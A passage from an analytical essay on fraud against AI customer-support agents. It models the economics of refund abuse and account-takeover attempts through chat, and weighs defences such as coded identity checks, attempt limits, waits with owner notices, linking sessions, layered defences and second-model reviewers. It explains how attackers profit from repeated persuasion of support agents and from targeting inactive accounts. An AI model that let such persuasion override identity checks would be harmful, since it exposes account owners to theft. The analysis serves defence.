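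A false claim can cost a merchant far more than the profit on a sale. One fruit seller told Zhang and colleagues that an order earns about one yuan in profit. A false claim on a 20-yuan order costs the seller 19 yuan in goods and other expenses, which cancels the profit from 19 honest orders.

### No measured rise from AI support agents

The evidence does not show a measurable rise in small-value abuse caused by AI support agents. The best-known figures on refund fraud come from companies that sell protection against it. Dataconomy's *Retailers struggle to spot AI-doctored images in refund requests* (2025) reports an estimate by one of them, Forter, that claims with AI-doctored images had risen by more than 15% that year. Retail Gazette's *Retailers face surge in AI-generated fake damage claims and refund scams* (2026) relays Forter's later assertion that these claims are the fastest-growing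 form of return abuse, which could be true even if they are still a small problem.

Retailers themselves describe a smaller problem. In Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026), the bag maker Bogg says it sees AI-generated damage photos only a couple of times a month. Boll & Branch, which sells expensive bedding, found a handful in a review of recent claims, though its chief executive admits that others probably got through. China Daily (2025) reports several suspected cases in three months at a small fruit shop. Yofi, another fraud-prevention company, says it now sees such claims daily across its merchants, but it works with thousands of brands, so each brand may still see very few.

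Modern Retail also cites an industry estimate that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent, at a cost of over $100 billion a year. That total includes returns of worn clothes and empty boxes, and does not separate out fraud that involves AI.

Even if fake damage claims are rising, AI support agents may not be the cause. The new tool in most reported cases is the customer's image generator, which would work just as well on a web form or a tired employee. The Chinese platforms approve many refunds using simple rules about price and keywords. Some workers told Zhang and colleagues that platform chatbots mistake AI-generated pictures for real quality problems, but the interviews don't show how often this happens. Fraud may also concentrate on cheap goods because companies check those claims least, and they would do so however much an attempt cost the fraudster.

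A retailer could test the prediction by comparing false claims per thousand orders before and after introducing an AI support agent. Ideally, the agent would handle only some customers, chosen at random. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### When ignoring fraud is cheaper

A company that wants to maximise profit should not try to stop all of this. Let f be the share of claims that are false, v the company's loss on a false claim and k the cost of checking one claim. If checks catch every false claim, checking all of them pays only when

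f · v > k

Suppose a false claim costs the company $20 and a check costs $4. If 50 claims in 1,000 are false, paying every claim without checking loses $1,000 to false claims, while checking every claim costs $4,000, so the company does better to pay. Checks also annoy honest customers, which adds to the cost of checking. One platform worker told Zhang and colleagues that refund-only claims of up to 20 yuan (about $3) are basically approved automatically and written off as an "internal loss".

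The same reasoning applies to free computing. The opinion column *This problem might not need a solution* (2026) argues that companies may do best to ignore a few coding requests and concentrate on serving customers. If a second model screened chats at 0.1 cents each, it would cost $1,000 per million chats to prevent the $440 of misuse calculated earlier.

However, the party that sets a refund policy does not always pay for the refunds. Zhang and colleagues found that merchants on Chinese platforms bear losses from refund-only rules that they cannot opt out of. A platform can spend less on checking claims and keep buyers happy partly at the merchants' expense, so it may tolerate more fraud than the merchants would.

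Repeat claimants can suddenly make the policy unprofitable. In the example, with 950 honest claims, checking becomes cheaper once there are about 238 false ones. Two people who each filed 100 claims, as the man in Hunan did, would raise the number of false claims from 50 to 250. A generous policy also attracts such people once they learn where the limit is. An AI support agent could make this worse if it learns from past cases. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents with memory, lists the risk that an agent turns past small refunds into a general rule and so encourages abuse.

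A company can respond by checking customers instead of individual claims. An investigation that costs $40 is too expensive for a single $20 refund, but cheap if it prevents the next 99. Some platforms already approve the first few requests from a normal account and look harder at frequent claimants. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted by 肖, recommends human review for frequent claimants, new accounts and large orders, and says software can do the first review of ordinary small claims.

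This works well against a customer with one account but much less well against someone with 75 phones. According to the online summary of the Hunan case, platforms temporarily marked the man's whole county as high-risk, so his neighbours may have had more trouble getting legitimate refunds.

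## Which defences make these attacks unprofitable

A defence can end an attack for profit without stopping every attempt, as long as it pushes the attacker's costs above the takings. In the invented example, an attacker opens chats with an AI support agent at 10 cents each, takes over an account in 3% of them, pays $40 to monetise each account and sells it for $100. His total profit is

N · [s · ((1 − r) · G − m) − c] − F

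Here N is the number of chats before the company shuts the method down, s is the success rate and r is the share of stolen accounts that owners get back. G is the sale price, m is the cost of monetisation, c is the cost of a chat and F is the fixed cost of finding the method. If owners get no accounts back (r = 0), the bracketed term is $1.70 per chat.

Suppose the company redesigns its account recovery service. At present, when a customer cannot log in, the agent checks a few personal details and changes the email address on the account. The table shows how the attacker's profit changes if the company adds one defence at a time. The assumptions, like the rest of the example, are invented.

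| Defence | Term it changes | Assumption | Average profit per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | $1.70 |
| Software sends recovery codes only to addresses on file | Success rate | The attacker controls the address of one target in 1,000 | −$0.04 |
| Each request needs a fresh phone number | Marginal cost | A number costs $1 | $0.70 |
| A wait before access, with notice to the owner | Gain | Owners stop 90% of thefts | $0.08 |
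| Owners can reclaim accounts after a sale | Gain | Owners reclaim 90% | −$1.00 |
| The company links similar chats | Chats before shutdown | It stops the attack after 500 | $1.70, but a loss of $1,150 after $2,000 of probing |

Several mediocre defences combined can work as well as one good one. If the company halves the success rate to 1.5%, owners stop half of the thefts during the wait, and each chat costs the attacker 50 cents, he loses an average of 5 cents per chat.

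### Identity checks in ordinary code

The first defence is to let only a separate tool, not the model, release an account. The agent can still explain the process and calm an upset customer. The tool sends a code to an address that was on the account before the conversation began, and an attacker cannot change that address by persuading the agent.

Meta promised to fix the email address check before relaunching its recovery tool, and it was also reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms. In its letter to Nebraska's attorney general, Meta does not mention waiting periods, limits on attempts or ways to link attempts to each other. Comparing the email address given in a request with the one on the account would have stopped the Instagram takeovers. But this check also turns away owners who have lost access to their old email address, so the service needs another way for them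 to recover their accounts.

The NIST standard by Temoshok and colleagues bases its account recovery requirements on how strong the account's normal login is. For an account with only a password, one recovery code of any permitted kind is enough. An account with two-factor authentication requires two codes obtained in different ways, one code plus a login factor that still works, or a repeat of the original proof of identity. Codes expire after ten minutes if sent by text message, 24 hours if sent by email, and 21 days if posted within the mainland United States. Providers must let customers register at least two recovery addresses, so that losing one does not lock them out.

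NIST permits a conversation with an agent as an additional method, but that conversation is not enough to recover either kind of account. Read strictly, the standard lets an AI support agent help with a recovery but not waive the codes. NIST writes for government agencies, so a social network or a shop does not have to follow the standard.

A bug like Meta's in a coded check lets every attacker through, whereas a model that is fooled by 3% of attackers still stops the other 97%. The company therefore needs other defences that would still work if the check failed.

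### Making each attempt cost more

Some checks don't verify identity but still cost the attacker money. Google has used one that accepts a code sent to any phone number, even one with no connection to the account. Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, measured how this and 13 other checks performed against more than 350,000 real hijacking attempts. Bots failed the any-phone check every time, although some may only have been testing passwords and never tried to pass it. Phishers, who had already stolen the victim's password, passed it 55% of the time. In the invented example, a phone number would have to cost more than $1.70 for that expense alone to make the attack unprofitable.

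Having to buy personal details can also raise an attacker's cost per target. In the earlier example, an attacker paid $2 for each target's details and lost 30 cents per attempt, assuming he gave up on a target after one chat. If he can return with the same details, and the agent's refusals are partly random, he can spread the $2 over many chats.

| Chats allowed per account | Chance of takeover | Average profit per target |
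|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | −$0.30 |
| 3 | 8.7% | $2.95 |
| No limit | 100% eventually | $54.67 |

Having to buy details is therefore an obstacle to attackers only if the company also limits the total number of attempts on each account across chat, email and telephone, and at these prices even a limit of three is too high.

NIST's cap of 100 consecutive failures is meant for guessed codes and would be far too high for refused conversations. Temoshok and colleagues suggest bot-screening tests, and waits that grow from 30 seconds to an hour as failures accumulate, to make it harder for an attacker to lock out the owner on purpose. The redesigned service could also close only the chat route after a refusal and still accept a saved recovery code.

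### Delays, notices and reversals

A customer who has lost access to every registered address cannot receive a code. The redesigned service makes this customer wait three days, and meanwhile sends every address on the account a link to cancel the request.

Nobody will answer if the request came from the real owner, who has lost access to those addresses. If a thief made the request, the owner can probably still read the message and cancel. The company can therefore use the wait to check identity through the owner's own email account, which costs it nothing but requires the customer to be patient.

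At the same success rate, reclaiming accounts after a sale hurts the attacker more than cancelling requests during the wait, because he has already paid to monetise the accounts. If owners get back 90% of stolen accounts after a sale, a buyer should pay only about $10 for a $100 account. That doesn't cover the $40 spent on monetisation, so the attacker loses a dollar per chat. If owners instead cancel 90% of the requests during the wait, he spends nothing on monetising those accounts and still makes $60 on each of the rest. He then earns 8 cents per chat, and needs 25,000 chats instead of about 1,180 to recover the $2,000 he spent on probing. To make the attack unprofitable, owners would have to reclaim about 57% of accounts after a sale or stop about 94% of thefts during the wait. Stopping a theft early is still much better for the owner, so the company should offer both cancellation during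 the wait and recovery afterwards.

The 90% is an assumption, and the available data suggest that far fewer victims recover their accounts. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2022 Consumer Impact Report Reveals Effects of Social Media Account Takeover* describes the American charity's survey, in which 70% of victims had permanently lost their accounts. If owners reclaimed only 30%, the attacker would still make 80 cents per chat. Security Magazine adds that the survey had only 97 respondents, all of whom had reported a takeover, and people who get their accounts back quickly have less reason to report one. Most respondents had lost Instagram accounts. Newer figures in the charity's *2026 Trends in Identity Report Webinar* cover identity crime of all kinds. Of victims who lost no money, 53% said that their case was resolved, compared with 9% of those who suffered any financial harm. As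 far as anyone knows, none of these people had a three-day warning, so the surveys are better evidence of how hard it is to undo a theft than of how many thefts a warning would prevent.

An attacker can also choose accounts whose owners will not read the notice. Instagram shows when an account last posted, and many short usernames claimed in its early days probably belong to people who have stopped using them. If he can find owners who never read the notice, his profit returns to $1.70 per chat, even if 90% of all owners would have cancelled. The service could require stronger proof for long-inactive accounts, but their owners are also the most likely to have lost access to their old addresses.

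NIST sets no minimum wait. The notice it requires must go to all of the owner's electronic addresses and explain what to do if the owner did not make the request. If the only such address is the one that received the recovery code, the provider must also send a letter. The letter is a sensible precaution against a thief who controls the email account, but it takes days to arrive. Without a wait, the thief could have sold the recovered account by then.

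Once an intruder has read a private message, nobody can undo it. According to Meta's letter, the information that the Instagram intruders could have seen included direct messages, dates of birth and connected accounts. The redesigned service therefore lets customers back in after the wait but keeps old messages, payments and username changes locked for a few more days. This adds little inconvenience for most honest customers, who mainly want to use their accounts again.

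### Linking attempts across sessions

A thief in a single chat looks like a customer who has lost an email address, but the fraud is easier to spot across two hundred chats in which different customers use the same phrases and supply newly created addresses. Temoshok and colleagues list signals that a provider may monitor, including the speed and timing of activity, typing rhythm, browser settings, location and internet addresses known for abuse, though they warn that most of these affect customers' privacy. They also recommend recording the device and internet address from which someone adds a new login method. These records would help the company find an attacker's other victims once it has found one victim.

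Mass attacks are visible, as Herley stressed, and here that helps defenders. Georgetown University researcher Andrew Lohn adds in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that defenders who discover an attack can trace it to its source and disrupt later ones too. An attacker can avoid this by changing his wording, device and phone number each time, but those changes take money or effort. When defenders link attempts, they therefore make each additional attack more expensive or laborious for careful attackers too.

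### What honest customers lose

Every defence described so far also obstructs legitimate customers. The best data on this come from the same Google study, which recorded the outcomes of 1.2 million checks on users who were almost all legitimate. The middle column of the table below covers people recovering an account from a familiar device or network.

| Check | Honest users who passed during recovery | Phishing attempts blocked |
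|---|---|---|
| Prompt on a known device | 55% | 99% |
| Code texted to the phone on file | 42% | 96% |
| Code sent to a backup email address | 22% | 92% |
| Stating the phone number on file | 61% | 26% |
| Security question | 22% | 93% |
| Date the account was created | 13% | 91% |
| Printed backup code | 7% | Not measured |

The low pass rates include people who gave up or switched to another check. A person who fails one check may still get in, and 49.7% of recovery attempts succeeded in the same session. Within a week, 93.8% of users had access again. Not all of the other 6.2% were locked out for good, since some people rarely use their accounts. But the sample included only people on a device or network that Google recognised, and someone who has lost both their phone and laptop would presumably do worse.

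Security questions look effective in the table only because so few people know the answers. Honest users who attempted an answer during recovery were right 38% of the time, and phishers 22% of the time. The questions have little value as a defence because they also block most owners who try to answer them.

Even customers who own a phone may be unable to use it for verification. In an experiment reported by Google (2019), 38% of users did not have their phone with them when asked for it, and another 34% could not remember their secondary email address. Phone prompts have become more familiar since then, so the 38% figure may have fallen. A printed code should be ideal for a support desk, because an attacker cannot get it by talking to the company, but hardly any users could find theirs.

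Delays also slow service for legitimate customers. The US Social Security Administration began holding benefit claims made by telephone for three days to check them for fraud. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025) reports that the checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25%. They found two probable frauds among more than 110,000 claims, and the agency dropped the hold. If every claim waited the full three days, the combined wait was about 450 years for each probable fraud found.

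That result is a reason to avoid delaying everyone, but not to avoid all delays. The agency kept stricter checks on telephone requests to change the bank account that receives a person's benefits, which is much closer to an account takeover. In about a month, more than 20,000 such requests failed a security measure. Up to 72% of the people who made them did not try again, which the agency called "a strong indicator" that many were not legitimate. Nextgov/FCW objected that some may have been honest people who gave up. Google's data support this objection, because 25% to 64% of users on familiar devices abandoned the login when they faced a check that needed their phone. The agency's estimate that the tools saved $19.9 million is too high if it counts honest people who gave up as fraudsters.

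Being locked out of an account can be as bad as having it stolen. *SoK* (2024), a survey of research on logins and encryption, quotes a woman who "felt as if her house had burned down" when Google closed her account after wrongly flagging her for uploading inappropriate material.

A recovery service should be stricter when it faces more attacks. Suppose it receives 10,000 honest requests a month, and a stricter check would stop every theft but permanently lock out another 2% of honest customers, or 200 people. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a month and 3% succeed, the check prevents 30 thefts, so it is worthwhile only if a theft does more than about seven times as much harm as a lockout. At 10,000 attempts, it prevents 300 thefts and is worthwhile even if a lockout does up to 1.5 times as much harm as a theft. An AI support agent that makes attempts cheaper, and so more frequent, can therefore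 force a company to adopt checks that lock out more honest customers.

Strict recovery rules can also help thieves. A victim of account takeover usually has to recover the account through the same service, often after the thief has changed the email address and phone number. If the service accepts only the current contact details, it protects the thief. The redesigned service should therefore keep accepting the previous details for some time after any change, at least to cancel the change.

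### How many layers a company needs

Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, asks whether layers of defence can keep up if AI lets attackers make far more attempts. If there are n independent defences and each fails with probability p, one attempt gets past all of them with probability pⁿ. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

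This is the earlier formula for repeated attempts with pⁿ as the success rate. With four defences that each fail 5% of the time, 10,000 attempts have a 6% chance of at least one success. A fifth defence cuts that to 0.3%.

Weak defences can also be effective in combination. In one of Lohn's examples, ten defences that each fail 43% of the time keep the risk from five attackers to 0.1%. To hold the same risk against a million attempts, a company would need 25 such defences. Lohn calls such increases relatively small, and they are compared with a 200,000-fold increase in attempts, but a recovery service with 25 separate checks would lose most of its customers. Lohn acknowledges that extra defences can annoy users and slow them down.

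Attackers who learn from their failures are harder to stop. Lohn assumes that once such an attacker beats a defence, it stays broken unless the company detects the attacker and repairs everything. Beating a defence that fails 5% of the time takes 20 attempts on average, so beating 15 of them takes 300, of which 285 fail. At 10 cents per attempt, the attack costs about $30, so detection is the main deterrent.

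If the company detects 5% of failed attempts, an attacker's chance of staying undetected through 285 failures is 0.95²⁸⁵, or about 4.5 in 10 million. Lohn concludes that 100,000 such attackers together would have less than a 5% chance of even one breach.

This step greatly understates the risk because it treats every attacker as needing the average number of attempts. Lucky attackers need far fewer and are much more likely to escape notice. Suppose half of attackers beat a single defence without failing and the other half fail 38 times first. The average is still 19 failures, but 57% of these attackers would stay undetected, compared with the 38% calculated from the average.

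The correct method is to work out the chance of staying undetected for each possible number of failures and then take the average. If u is the chance that a failed attempt goes undetected, the result for n defences is

(p / (1 − (1 − p) · u))ⁿ

This correction and the figures based on it are new calculations, not Lohn's. With 15 defences, p = 0.05 and u = 0.95, an attacker has about a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of getting through undetected, 100 times the chance given by Lohn's method. Among 100,000 attackers, the chance of at least one breach is about 99%. If the company could also detect the successful attempt at each defence, the chance would still be about 87%.

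| 100,000 attackers who learn | Risk by Lohn's method | Corrected risk |
|---|---|---|
| 15 defences, p = 5%, 5% detection | 4.4% | 99% |
| Detection doubled to 10% | About 1 in 100 million | 1.2% |
| p halved to 2.5% | About 1 in 100 million | 0.9% |
| Defences doubled to 30 | About 1 in 50 million | 0.02% |

Lohn's general point still holds, because modest improvements in defence offset very large increases in the number of attackers. Bringing the risk below 5% takes 22 defences instead of 15, which are enough only against about 1,000 attackers. Even 22 may be too few, because the model counts an attacker who returns under a new name after being caught as another attacker.

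A recovery service is more likely to have four layers of defence than 15. A learning attacker succeeds undetected about half the time against one layer of this strength, and about 7% of the time against four. If the service with four layers detected half of all failed attempts instead of 5%, the rate of undetected success would fall to about 8 in 100,000. Better detection is more practical than extra layers for a service that cannot add many checks without losing customers.

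Two of Lohn's assumptions fit support desks badly. The first, that each attacker learns alone, understates the threat. The Instagram attackers shared their method on Telegram, so they could all use one lucky discovery. The second overstates the threat because it ignores that a repair prompted by one attacker can stop the others, as it usually does when every customer talks to the same agent.

### Defences that fail together

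The model's most important assumption is that defences fail independently. Suppose instead that in 1% of attempts something defeats every check at once, and that in the rest each check fails independently 4% of the time. One check then fails in about 5% of attempts, and two fail together in 1.2%, compared with 0.25% if all failures were independent. A third check lowers the risk only to 1.0%, and adding more checks of the same kind cannot bring it below 1%.

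Shared causes are common in account recovery. In the Google study, phishers passed 8% of the checks that sent a code to a backup email address, and Doerfler and colleagues suspect that some already had access to the backup account. According to *SoK*, people increasingly depend on one main account for access to many others, so whoever takes the main account can take the rest. The thief may also have the victim's phone. *The 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* says that the most common combination among victims of several incidents was account takeover with unauthorised access to a device, which happened to 178 people. In such cases, the thief may be able to see the texted code, the emailed code and the warning on the victim's device.

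NIST asks for two codes obtained in different ways because a thief is unlikely to get both a code saved on paper and a code sent by text. For the same reason, the redesigned service should run the address check and the notice to the owner on separate software. If Meta's tool had imposed a wait and sent a cancellation link to the old address, many owners could have stopped the takeovers despite the bug, unless the same bug had also sent that link to the thief.

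Companies may hope that a second model will be an independent check on the first. In the invented example, the agent is fooled in 3% of chats and the attacker breaks even at a success rate of 0.17%, so the second model would have to catch about 94% of the attempts that fooled the first to remove the attacker's profit. If the two models were independent and equally hard to fool, the second would catch 97%. If it missed a third of those attempts, the attacker would still make 50 cents per chat.

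The evidence on which case is more realistic is indirect. In the red-team contests, only some attacks carried over from one developer's model to another's, so a second model from another developer should be partly independent of the first. But if the second model reads only the transcript, a believable lie may deceive both. A smaller model that ignores the attacker's story and compares the request with the account's history could well be the better reviewer.

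The same applies to human reviewers, as De Ceukelaire's forged refund approval illustrated. They are independent to the extent that they use evidence the attacker did not supply, for example by calling the phone number on file. A five-minute call at $12 an hour would cost $1 per request. That is too much to spend on every forgotten password, but probably reasonable for the few customers who cannot produce any code.

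For valuable accounts, a company can ask the customer to appear in person. IDPro's guide notes that fraud is still possible with such checks, but they are much harder to attack at scale than a purely online service. A thief with a forged identity card has to travel to a bank branch and show his face for each account, which costs far more than 10 cents. Instagram has no branches, so its users have to rely on the other defences.
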